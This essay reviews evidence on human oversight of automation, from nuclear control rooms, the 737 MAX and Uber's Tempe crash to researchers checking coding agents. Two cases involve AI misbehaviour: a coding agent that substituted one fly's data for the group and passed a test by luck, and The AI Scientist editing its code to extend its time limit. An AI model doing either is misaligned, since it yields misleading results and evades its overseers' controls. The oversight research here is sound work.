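Simulators provide better evidence for the value of newcomers. In 1984 Woods reported on 99 simulated emergencies handled by 23 experienced nuclear crews. The crews noticed about half of their own slips, such as operating the wrong control, but none of their mistaken diagnoses, which were found only when someone from outside the crew intervened.

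But a newcomer who does not share the crew's false reassurance can still fail to diagnose the problem. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, reached the control room at about 4:45, more than an hour and a half before the valve was closed. He expected a routine shutdown but saw at once that this was something else, because he had never known the pressurizer level to go so high with the pressure low. He could not explain it either. Newcomers who succeed may do so partly because they arrive later, when more evidence is available.

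*Behind Human Error* suggests several techniques that should, in principle, make a fresh view more likely. A team can add someone with a different background, have some members form their own view separately, or ask one person to criticise the others' explanation. Better displays of whether the system is achieving its goals may also help. Separate review seems especially easy to arrange for AI agents, because a second reviewer can read the trace before seeing the first reviewer's opinion or the agent's own summary, either of which could pass on the mistaken interpretation.

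### When the written procedure does not fit

After Three Mile Island, the US regulator encouraged nuclear companies to write detailed procedures. Management at one plant required workers to follow them word for word. Larry Hirschhorn, who studied the plant, found that the procedures were incomplete, sometimes contradicted each other, and could not cover every new situation. Workers were at fault whether they departed from a procedure that turned out to be right or followed one that turned out to be wrong. They coped by quietly "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

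*Behind Human Error* reports that nuclear operators in simulated and real emergencies made two kinds of mistake with written instructions. Some kept following the steps after circumstances had changed. Others realised that the steps no longer fitted but adapted them badly, for example by missing a side effect. A manager who punishes only the mistake that caused the latest accident will encourage the other.

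Emilie Roth, Randall Mumaw and Peter Lewis examined the problem more closely in a 1994 study for the regulator. They used training simulators at two plants, with up to 11 crews from each. The crews faced versions of two emergencies. In one, coolant leaked from the reactor into a connected low-pressure system. In the other, the plant lost its normal means of removing heat. The researchers videotaped 38 runs and analysed partial transcripts. The crews had detailed emergency procedures, but these did not fully cover either event. In several runs, crews coped by working out what was happening and planning beyond the next written step.

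This is good evidence that following procedures doesn't remove the need for understanding. It is weaker evidence of how often real crews would succeed, because the researchers chose unusually demanding emergencies and the crews knew they were in a simulator, where something was bound to go wrong. Overseers of AI agents seldom have the advantage of expecting a failure.

Overseers may also have responsibility without much control. *Behind Human Error* describes early advisory programs that prompted a technician for data and then displayed a diagnosis. The technician was responsible for the result, but the program controlled the investigation. Technicians could be blamed for rejecting good advice, for accepting bad advice, or for failing to solve the problem themselves after correctly suspecting that the advice was bad. The last case is particularly relevant to someone who halts an agent and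 then has to finish a task they haven't been following closely.

### How operators watch a working plant

Operators spend most of their time watching a plant that seems to be running normally. Mumaw and colleagues (2000) observed this work during ordinary shifts at two nuclear plants with different kinds of control room. They found that the hard part was deciding which of many changes deserved attention, rather than spotting a faint abnormal signal on a quiet panel. The panels were never quiet, because readings fluctuated, equipment was out for repair, and many alarms were irrelevant in the current circumstances.

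The operators responded by rearranging their surroundings. They reduced meaningless change so that important readings stood out. Some left the door of a chart recorder open to remind themselves and their colleagues to check it more often. They also adjusted alarm limits so that an alarm would sound when a slow process reached the point where they needed to act. Operators at both plants used similar strategies, which suggests that they were responding to the work itself and not to one awkward control room. The study didn't measure whether these strategies helped them detect more faults.

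Watching an agent's trace, with its routine errors and retries, is probably more like this than like waiting for a single red light. An overseer who expects an agent to edit 40 files could set an alert for the 41st instead of judging every edit as it happens. The operators could devise such reminders because they knew what the plant was supposed to do next, whereas the pilots of the 737 MAX lacked that knowledge about a part of their aircraft.

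### Software the pilots had not heard of

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward. When the wings met the air at a steep angle, the engines produced extra lift that tended to raise the nose further. To counteract this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor reported a steep angle while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS tilted the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. A pilot could interrupt MCAS with electric switches on the control column. Five seconds after the pilot released them, it could start again if the sensor still reported a steep angle.

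Before the first crash, Boeing's pilot manuals did not explain MCAS, and its pilot training did not cover it. The company expected pilots to treat any MCAS malfunction as a "runaway stabilizer", an old fault with a well-known checklist. The checklist tells the crew to turn off the stabilizer's electric motor with two cutout switches. In the textbook version of that fault, the stabilizer keeps moving, but MCAS moved it in bursts and stopped whenever the pilot countered it.

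On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX flew to Jakarta with a newly fitted sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain eventually used the cutout switches, and the flight landed safely. An off-duty pilot was also in the cockpit, and Bloomberg reported in March 2019 that this third pilot had worked out what to do. If so, this is another case in which someone outside the operating crew found the solution. Afterwards the crew reported the airspeed and altitude warnings to the maintenance staff, but did not mention that they had needed to turn off the stabilizer motor.

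A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times without using the cutout switches, which the previous evening's crew had used to stop it. Then he handed control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

### How Boeing tested its assumption about pilots

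In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board published its review of the assumptions behind the design. Boeing had tested whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated by mistake, using a simulator to move the stabilizer as MCAS would. It did not simulate a faulty sensor as the cause, so the tests left out the other warnings that the same false reading sets off. On the accident flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and messages told the pilots that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

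The board found that none of the three crews who faced the failure, including the one that landed safely, had responded as Boeing had assumed. It recommended that manufacturers consider the combined effect of all the alerts a fault could produce. Boeing had tested only whether pilots could handle a moving stabilizer when little else was wrong.

A company that tests its overseers by inserting one obviously dangerous command into a tidy trace would repeat this mistake. It would be more useful to create the underlying fault, such as a wrong entry in a configuration file, and let the agent produce whatever errors, retries and confident explanations follow.

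### Why a warning did not save the second crew

On 6 November 2018 Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about the failure, and the US aviation regulator made the bulletin's instructions mandatory the next day. Boeing and the regulator explained that a false sensor reading could cause repeated nose-down movements, listed the warnings that might accompany them, and directed pilots to the runaway stabilizer checklist. Airlines received the name MCAS in a separate message a few days later.

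On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa, and its left sensor failed almost immediately. The captain's control column shook for the rest of the flight. About 35 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabilizer, the first officer correctly called for the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. Less than four minutes later the aircraft hit the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

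The cutout switches stopped MCAS from moving the stabilizer but left it in a nose-down position, and the pilots had to restore it by turning the trim wheel by hand. The engines were still at take-off power and the aircraft was gaining speed, which increased the force of the air on the stabilizer. The first officer reported that the manual trim was not working. The crew appear, from the flight data, to have eventually turned the electric motor back on. They made two brief nose-up corrections. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabilizer again, and they could not recover from the dive.

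The instructions did include a note that pilots could use the electric switches to ease the forces *before* turning the motor off, but the note didn't explain that the wheel might be too hard to turn at high speed. *Behind Human Error* describes an experiment that suggests why an explanation might have helped. People assembling an electrical circuit made more errors when they had only a list of steps than when they also learned how the steps related to the way the device worked. The comparison is only suggestive, because assembling a circuit is much calmer work than flying a damaged aircraft. The crew had also had little opportunity to practise. Boeing acknowledged in 2019 that software in 737 MAX simulators had not correctly reproduced the forces on the hand wheel.

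Investigators still disagree about how much the crew could have done. Ethiopia's final report attributed the crash to MCAS. The American safety board accepted that MCAS was a cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures, including reducing engine power. Both positions are compatible with the main facts. A calm crew with the bulletin in front of them might well have saved the aircraft, but these two pilots had a few minutes, a shaking control column and several conflicting warnings. The procedure also worked only if they controlled their speed and did the steps in the right order.

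The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review of research on operators treats noticing, understanding, deciding, acting and teamwork as separate functions, each of which can fail for its own reasons. The Ethiopian crew noticed the trouble and made a correct first decision, but they lacked a practised way to get from that decision to a safe aircraft. The overseer of an AI agent may have the same difficulty after pressing stop. If the agent was halfway through merging customer records, halting it prevents further merges but leaves the database in a state nobody planned. The overseer then needs to know whether to restore a backup, finish the merge by hand or keep other programs away from the data. Restarting the agent to clean up may also restart the original fault.

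## Safety drivers in self-driving cars

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads hire safety drivers to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over before a crash. Safety driving was probably the first large occupation devoted to watching autonomous AI systems for failures. The Ethiopian pilots knew almost immediately that something was wrong with their aircraft, but a safety driver may sit for weeks without needing to prevent anything serious. The best-documented disaster involving a safety driver happened in Arizona in 2018, when sensors and cameras recorded both the car and the driver.

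### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the seconds before the crash. The safety driver, whom Uber called an operator, was alone in the car.

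| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects an object and labels it a vehicle, outside the car's path | Looking down since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Label switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicted path switches between standing still and travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Label changes to "bicycle", still outside the car's path | Looking down |
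| 1.5 | Label changes to "other", partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Label changes to "bicycle", directly in the car's path; software registers an emergency and holds off braking | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Software disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

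The software detected Herzberg in good time but never labelled her a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a typical goal for that kind of object, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded the past positions. As Herzberg walked steadily across the road, the software treated her as a series of new objects, most of them apparently standing still or moving along the next lane. It also did not treat crossing the road as a possible goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

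When the software finally predicted a collision, it waited a second before responding. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software could check the danger and the operator could take over. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if braking could still prevent the crash, and by then it was too late. Uber was relying on the operator in the emergencies its software handled worst, yet the software didn't alert her when the delay began.

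Volvo's emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three, compared with 39 in the actual crash.

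### What the operator and the company had seen before

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash. It gave her distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

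On the previous lap, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had travelled it about 50,000 times. Suppose an operator has to rescue the software on average once in 10,000 runs. An operator with 73 runs would have less than a 1 per cent chance of having seen such an emergency, while a fleet with 50,000 runs should have had about five. A company can therefore build a pattern library that individual overseers could not build from their own experience, but only if it collects the cases and passes them on.

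That library already included jaywalkers. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and the company's training used motorised dummies to simulate them. In hindsight, someone at Uber could have foreseen this kind of crash by comparing the hazards in the operators' training with those the software could predict.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then removed the second person, which allowed it to run more cars, and gave the driver a tablet for the notes. The driver had to look away from the road to use it. The NTSB thought a second person could have spotted hazards and reminded the driver of her duties. Cruise, a self-driving company affiliated with General Motors, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

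Uber had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely checked such recordings. Its occasional checks between April 2017 and February 2018 still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on her professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which directly measured whether she was watching the road.

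When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car. New cameras alerted the operator and sent a report to a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. Uber also removed the one-second delay before braking, and said that false alarms had not increased, at least at its new top speed of 25 miles an hour.

### Why reliable automation is hard to supervise

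The underlying problem is much older than self-driving cars. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automating an industrial process can make its human operators' job harder. Designers may automate because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate, including rescuing the process when something unusual happens. The operators have to take over when the work is hardest, and they have had less practice. Users of AI agents may also lose skill this way.

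One mechanism is automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less than the job requires, usually because the system seldom fails. The NTSB cites evidence of it in industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation, as well as research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Each time someone looks away and nothing happens, they learn that looking away seems safe. Some of this inattention is reasonable, since nobody can watch everything, but in a car a single missed failure can kill someone.

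The NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of complacency. She also broke a clear rule by streaming a show through the entire trip, and complacency doesn't excuse that. But she was far from the only operator to break the phone rules, so dismissing her would not have solved the problem.

Someone who has been watching instead of driving may also struggle to take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. They may first have to work out the car's speed and position, which a person at the controls already has a sense of. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, compared manual driving with automation that steers and controls speed under a driver's supervision. With the automation on, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later and closer to a collision. When they drove themselves, most acted before the hazard forced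 them to.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and waited

Inattention is only part of the problem, so keeping drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel is not enough. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 106 Volvo employees. Each sat behind the wheel on a test track while the car drove itself smoothly behind another car for half an hour. The car in front then swerved, revealing an obstacle about three seconds ahead, either a full garbage bag or an inflatable car.

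In the first experiment, 30 drivers received brief instructions and no reminders to pay attention, and the car braked for the obstacle by itself. Eleven looked away for more than eight seconds at some point, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

The other 76 drivers, in the second and third experiments, were in a car that did not brake for the obstacle. All 76 received warnings if they looked away for too long. The 60 in the third experiment were also told in training that the car would not detect objects on the road. For most, the training was a half-hour class about a week earlier. Half of these 60 also received reminders to hold the wheel. The warnings and reminders got drivers to watch the road and hold the wheel, but 21 of the 76 still hit the obstacle. Of those 21, nine were among the 30 drivers reminded to hold the wheel, and seven of the nine had their hands on it shortly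 before the crash.

Most of the trained drivers who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act. One recalled thinking that the car "might handle this". Unlike the operator in Tempe, who had failed to look, these drivers had not anticipated what the car would do. An overseer of an AI agent could make the track drivers' mistake even after reading every line of the trace. When an agent is about to delete a folder, the overseer may wait for it to make a backup because it did so on every earlier run. It would be safer to decide beforehand to stop the agent if it issues a delete command before the backup exists.

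The experiments don't perfectly separate attention from anticipation. In the second experiment, all five drivers who crashed were looking ahead throughout the last five seconds, which is strong evidence that looking is not enough. But in the third, 38 per cent of those who crashed glanced away during those seconds, compared with 7 per cent of those who avoided the obstacle. Drivers who crashed also reported more trust in the car, but they gave these ratings afterwards and may have been justifying their inaction. The 28 per cent crash rate is a poor guide to ordinary roads, because everyone knew they were in a study with a backup safety driver on board, and two of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they had deliberately chosen not to intervene.

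In the second experiment, the car also drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before the bag appeared, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. Every driver experienced the drift, so we can't tell whether it made people more careful, but it didn't prepare all of them for a different kind of failure.

Drivers seem to do better when they can see a failure coming. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to identify predictable failures of a car's automation and compared their responses to these with their responses to failures that gave no warning, such as an algorithmic error. Before the predictable failures, the drivers changed how they watched the road, put their hands on the wheel sooner and took over sooner. The study was small, but it suggests that a list of an agent's limits is most useful if it also includes what an overseer will see as the agent approaches each one.

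### How safety drivers learn a car's weak spots

Professional safety drivers get much more practice than half an hour on a track. For *Work with AI and Work for AI*, Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 of them in China, who between them had worked for eight companies. They had done the job for six months to five and a half years.

The drivers' companies trained them to operate the cars but told them little about how the software worked. Many found the classroom lessons hard to apply. One knew that the radar often missed low objects but found it difficult to use that fact when an obstacle suddenly appeared. The drivers were learning to recognize patterns in the cars' behavior from frights on public roads. The driver who knew about the radar said that after a fright, you remember the lesson and handle it better next time. Another needed about a year to get to know the car and felt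 increasingly able to predict it.

Some companies wanted to study their cars' errors and asked drivers not to take over too quickly. Others told drivers to act as soon as something felt wrong. Companies can learn more about the car when drivers wait, but the drivers then have less time to prevent a crash. One driver admitted to occasionally letting the car behave strangely on an empty road out of curiosity. Drivers said that in a real emergency they would ignore company policy and follow their intuition. Unlike the drivers who crashed on the Volvo track, 21 of the 26 drivers preferred to take control in risky situations even if the car might be right.

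Drivers also had to predict how other people would react to the car. Cautious software made the cars drive slowly and stop readily, so drivers had to watch for vehicles approaching from behind. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and other incidents involving its cars while they were driving themselves. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind.

Each software or hardware change made some of this knowledge unreliable. Engineers usually told the drivers only roughly what had changed, and did not know when the new version might fail. One driver almost hit an obstacle while testing a car that an engineer had declared fixed. Drivers who don't know how a car's faults have changed may take over needlessly for a fault that is gone, or too late for a new one. When an AI agent gets a new underlying model, the organisation using it could rerun tasks that the old version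 had failed and show overseers what has changed. This would not reveal faults that occur only on other tasks.

What drivers learned did not always reach the people who could fix the car. One driver kept guesses about faults private until certain, for fear of being wrong. Another had repeatedly reported a problem at one intersection and seen no improvement. Drivers also worried about blame. One explained that a driver may be responsible for causing an accident by taking over just before it, but has failed to do the job by not taking over.

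Almost all the drivers said supervising took more attention than driving, which seems to contradict the research on complacency. *Work with AI and Work for AI* offers several possible reasons. The drivers worked in unpredictable city traffic, usually for no more than an hour at a time, and could be hurt in a crash. They may also have been reluctant to admit lapses. The operator in Tempe told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed she had not. As with the nurses and fire commanders, interviews can't show how often the drivers' predictions were right.

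### When the monitor leaves the car

Some robotaxis, self-driving cars that carry paying passengers, now operate without a safety driver. Tesla's service in Austin, Texas, began in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). By autumn 2026, Tesla had also launched a fully autonomous service with a new vehicle, the Cybercab.

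Remote staff take over part of the safety driver's job. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has described its remote workers as advisers. A car in a confusing situation, such as a blocked road, can request their help, but its software keeps control of the driving. Tesla's remote operators can intervene more directly. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counts five interventions by remote operators in recent US crash reports. Remote control has risks of its own. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a Tesla crash reported as a remote-operator collision.

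A worker who waits for a request can help only if the software detects that it needs help. This may be enough when a car has stopped at a closed road, but it would not have helped in Tempe, where the software did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. An AI agent that asks its user whenever it is uncertain offers the same partial protection, because it will not ask about a mistake it has not detected.

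People still supervise from the driver's seat in privately owned cars, some of which check whether the driver is paying attention. Tesla owners interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described cars that beeped and handed back control when drivers forgot to nudge the steering wheel. One owner had been listening to music or talking on the phone when this happened. But a nudge shows only that a hand is on the wheel. The check would miss drivers like those on the Volvo track, who were holding the wheel but expected the car to avoid the obstacle.

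It is hard to tell from public records how many crashes human monitors prevent. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) gives the number of crashes in the Cybercab service's first two months, but that count leaves out crashes that remote staff prevented and times they intervened needlessly. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) covers cases involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems, but redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn from these cases.

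Companies could produce better evidence by recording every intervention and simulating what the car would have done without it. Uber did something similar after its crash in Tempe. It simulated the crash with newer software and found that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. To find out what safety drivers miss, companies would also need to search ordinary trips for errors that happened to cause no harm.

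## A biology laboratory that checks coding agents

People have no reason to look for an error that happens to cause no harm. In October 2025 a researcher in a computational biology laboratory described such an error by a coding agent, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. The agent had given an acceptable answer to a question about fruit flies. The researchers found that its method was wrong only when they went through its steps.

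Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe their fieldwork in the laboratory. The biologists and computer scientists there test how well agents do ordinary laboratory work. They turn pieces of that work, such as computing a summary statistic or drawing a plot, into repeatable tasks for agents including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They examine the outputs, traces and logs afterwards, as auditors do, rather than watching continuously while the agents work.

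### One fly in place of the group

One task used data from an experiment in which researchers filmed flies while an LED turned on and off. Tracking software estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame. The agent had to compare the flies' speed with the light on and with it off. The laboratory normally calculates each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then averages across the flies.

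The agent skipped the calculation for each fly. It picked one fly with a lot of labelled data and in effect used copies of that fly's data for all the others. By chance, this fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the result fell within the researchers' margin for a correct answer. At first they thought the run had succeeded. The lead researcher, Ryo (a pseudonym), later called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

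An invented example shows how much luck was involved. Suppose the light makes ten flies speed up by an average of 5 millimetres a second, with individual flies ranging from 1 to 9, and the researchers accept any answer between 4 and 6. The agent passes if it picks a fly that speeds up by 5 and fails if it picks one that speeds up by 9, though it has made the same mistake both times. A single fly also can't show how much flies differ, which a biologist has to know before claiming that the light affects flies in general.

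A wrong method can also pass a test by luck in other kinds of work. An agent asked to remove duplicate customers might delete every second row of the table. If the test table lists each customer twice, in consecutive rows, the result will be correct.

A second data set in which the fly with the most labels was unusually slow would probably have exposed the agent's shortcut without anyone reading the trace. To design that test, someone would have to suspect that an agent might use one fly to represent the rest. Testing on several ordinary data sets requires less foresight, because the shortcut is unlikely to pass by luck on all of them.

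### Legs that should alternate

Another task was to label moments in a fly's leg movement as stance, when the leg is on the ground, or swing, when it is in the air. Software records the position of the tip of each leg in every frame. The agent has to turn position into velocity and smooth it, because otherwise noise would make the labels flicker. It can then apply a cutoff, for example by calling anything above 20 millimetres a second a swing. The labels make sense only while the fly is walking, since a grooming fly moves its legs too, so the agent also has to line up the velocities with a second file that records whether the fly was walking in each frame.

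Ryo's first check is a plot of the left and right front legs' positions over a couple of seconds. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he expects one line to rise as the other falls, much as the fire commander expected the smoke to turn white. If the lines don't alternate, something went wrong early in the analysis. The check takes only a glance and works whatever method the agent uses later.

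A run can pass this check and still be wrong. The programming language Python numbers list items from 0, while MATLAB numbers them from 1. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label can end up one frame away from the movement it describes. The program reports no error, and the lines on the plot still alternate because the mistake affects both legs equally.

How much this error matters depends on what the biologist is measuring. If a swing lasts ten frames, a shift of one frame mislabels one frame at the start and one at the end. That would hardly change the total time a leg spends in the air, but it could spoil a study of how many frames a leg takes to respond to a light. The biologist could catch the error by finding a video frame in which a leg visibly leaves the ground and checking whether the label changes there. Like the nurse's laboratory blood test,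 this check compares the result with something outside the process that may have gone wrong.

Passi and Singh present Ryo's plot as an example of real-time monitoring, although the team normally examines runs after they end. A user could draw the same plot halfway through a run, before later steps build on a mistake.

### Knowing what a sound method must preserve

To recognise these mistakes, Ryo needed to know that flies differ from one another, that their legs alternate, and that Python indexes from 0 and MATLAB from 1. He did not need to know how the language model inside the agent works. Someone who knows what an analysis must preserve can ask at each step how an agent might lose it, and may find a failure that is in nobody's pattern library. The researchers could recognise the mistake of substituting one fly for the group without having seen an agent make it before, because it broke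 a rule they already followed in their own work.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers some evidence on a much larger scale, from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript and rated how much the user knew about the task. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by stating exactly which accounting rules a program must enforce and noticing a case it mishandled. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15 per cent of experts' sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 4 per cent of novices' sessions. A background in software mattered less. Across all sessions, people in software jobs met this standard about 30 per cent of the time and everyone else about 26 per cent.

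However, the expertise rating partly depended on what users asked Claude to verify and how often they corrected it, so the rating already reflected some good supervision. Anthropic also could not see what happened after a session. If the tests passed and the user was satisfied, Anthropic would have counted the one-fly run as a success. The figures are therefore better evidence that subject knowledge helps people recover from visible problems than that it helps them find hidden errors.

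The laboratory cases do concern hidden errors, but they are a few stories from one laboratory. Passi and Singh do not report how many runs the researchers examined, how often agents made these mistakes, or how often the researchers suspected a mistake that wasn't there. Errors were also easier to detect in this setting. The researchers were running a benchmark, a set of standard tests, so they could repeat a run and compare its result with a reference answer. They expected failures because their job was to find them. A scientist using an agent for a new analysis has no reference answer and may have a deadline. Nobody was relying on the benchmark results, so the cases can't show whether the researchers would have stopped a harmful action in time.

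### Four conditions for oversight

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight requires knowledge, observation, control and intervention. Knowledge means adequately understanding the agent's abilities, limits, controls and typical failures. Observation means being able to see and interpret its intermediate steps, assumptions and use of tools as well as its final output. Control means being able to direct its work, for example by restricting its access to data. Intervention means stepping in early enough to pause, redirect, undo or shut down the work.

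Intervention depends on the other three. An overseer who can't tell that the agent is using only one fly has no reason to pause it. Passi and Singh say that the companies whose agents they have observed concentrate on intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. They define knowledge mostly as knowledge of the agent, though their own cases depend at least as much on knowledge of flies. Elsewhere, they say that anticipating failure requires understanding the task and its professional standards.

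Observation is difficult even when a system records everything. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a team of five agents, was asked which two US presidents' birthplaces lie furthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words. But an overseer who reads only the result may lack the necessary evidence. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether a language model could spot flaws in research done by AI systems. The model did little better than chance with only the finished paper, and much better with the logs and code. A human reader would face the same gaps in the paper, but might not have the patience to read the logs.

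An agent may also get around an overseer's controls. In 2024 the company Sakana AI tested The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes up the results. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to extend the limit by editing the code. Overseers can reduce this risk by putting limits where the agent can't edit them.

Instructions are another form of control, and the laboratory team disagreed about how detailed they should be. A minimal prompt gave the agent only the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made helper functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so the team would learn little about the agent from its success. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal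 prompt cost more to run.

A user who only wants a correct analysis can write "calculate the averages for each fly first" without worrying about giving away the solution. But they have to think of that instruction, and nobody can spell out every step they take for granted. When the team used a minimal prompt, the agent had to supply more of the method itself, which made its assumptions easier to see. This suggests that users could find the steps that need spelling out by trying a minimal prompt on data that doesn't matter and looking for bad assumptions, then write instructions for the real run.

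### How experienced developers check an agent's work

Most people who use coding agents don't work in a laboratory set up to test the agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025. All used agents at work at least once a week, and 12 used them daily. The developers set limits before a run, worked out plans with the agent, and reviewed its output afterwards. They rarely watched a run live, perhaps because they usually gave agents small tasks that took a minute or less.

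Reviewing was slow because developers found an agent's code harder to understand than their own, and each correction could change other parts of the code, which they had to read again. So they developed shortcuts. Many treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed files and summaries for anything odd. When they knew little about a subject, they tended to trust the agent. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month before, and told the interviewer, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

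The one-fly error could get past all of these shortcuts. An agent might plan to average across the flies and then not do it. Its answer would pass the test, and its output file would look tidy. A developer new to fly research would have no reason to object.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can check everything an agent does. The developers took more care when the stakes were higher. One read every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 13 named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern, more than named any other concern.

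Passing 200 random tests is good evidence that a program's failures are uncommon, but weak evidence that it has none. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, using the specification from a well-known 1986 experiment. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests. The researchers then ran these 48 on a million more. Twenty-seven never failed, 20 failed fewer than 1,000 times, and one failed 10,469 times. A program that fails 400 times in a million has about a 92 per cent chance of passing 200 such tests.

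One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident if the agents agreed. Agreement helps. When Ron and colleagues let programs vote in groups of three, the average number of failures per million fell from 387 to 131. But different agents can make the same mistake. Among pairs of faulty programs written with different tools, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs.

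The most common mistake was in the geometry. The program had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them if they form a long, flat triangle. Someone who knows geometry could think of testing a flat triangle without knowing which agent wrote the program.

The developer study also has limits. Twelve of its 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did its authors. Passi is an author of both this study and the laboratory study, so the two are not independent. Data & Society (2026), which published the laboratory study, lists him as a contract researcher at Microsoft. The interviews describe short tasks and agents from the summer of 2025, so developers may now watch long runs more closely. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of ten developers, similarly warns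 that agents have changed since its sessions in March 2026.

### How experience with agents ages

One developer had learned that after 30 minutes to an hour an agent "starts doing random things". This was useful to know in 2025 but may be wrong for a newer model. Someone who still relied on it might interrupt long runs that were going well and check short ones too little. Safety drivers had the same problem whenever engineers updated a car's software.

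Rare failures are especially hard to learn before a model changes. Suppose a failure occurs on average once in 2,000 sessions, an overseer sees 10 sessions a day, and the developer replaces the model after 85 working days, or about four months. The overseer will have seen 850 sessions by then. The chance that none of them contains the failure is (1,999/2,000)^850, or about 65 per cent, so the overseer has about a 35 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The chance of seeing it at least twice, which might begin to reveal a pattern, is about 7 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, the overseer would need about 6,000 sessions, or 600 working days with the same model.

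Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the overseer notices the failure. If they notice it half the time, the chance of learning about it from experience falls to about 19 per cent. Pooling cases helps, as it could have at Uber. Among ten overseers with the same workload, the chance that at least one encounters the failure is about 99 per cent.

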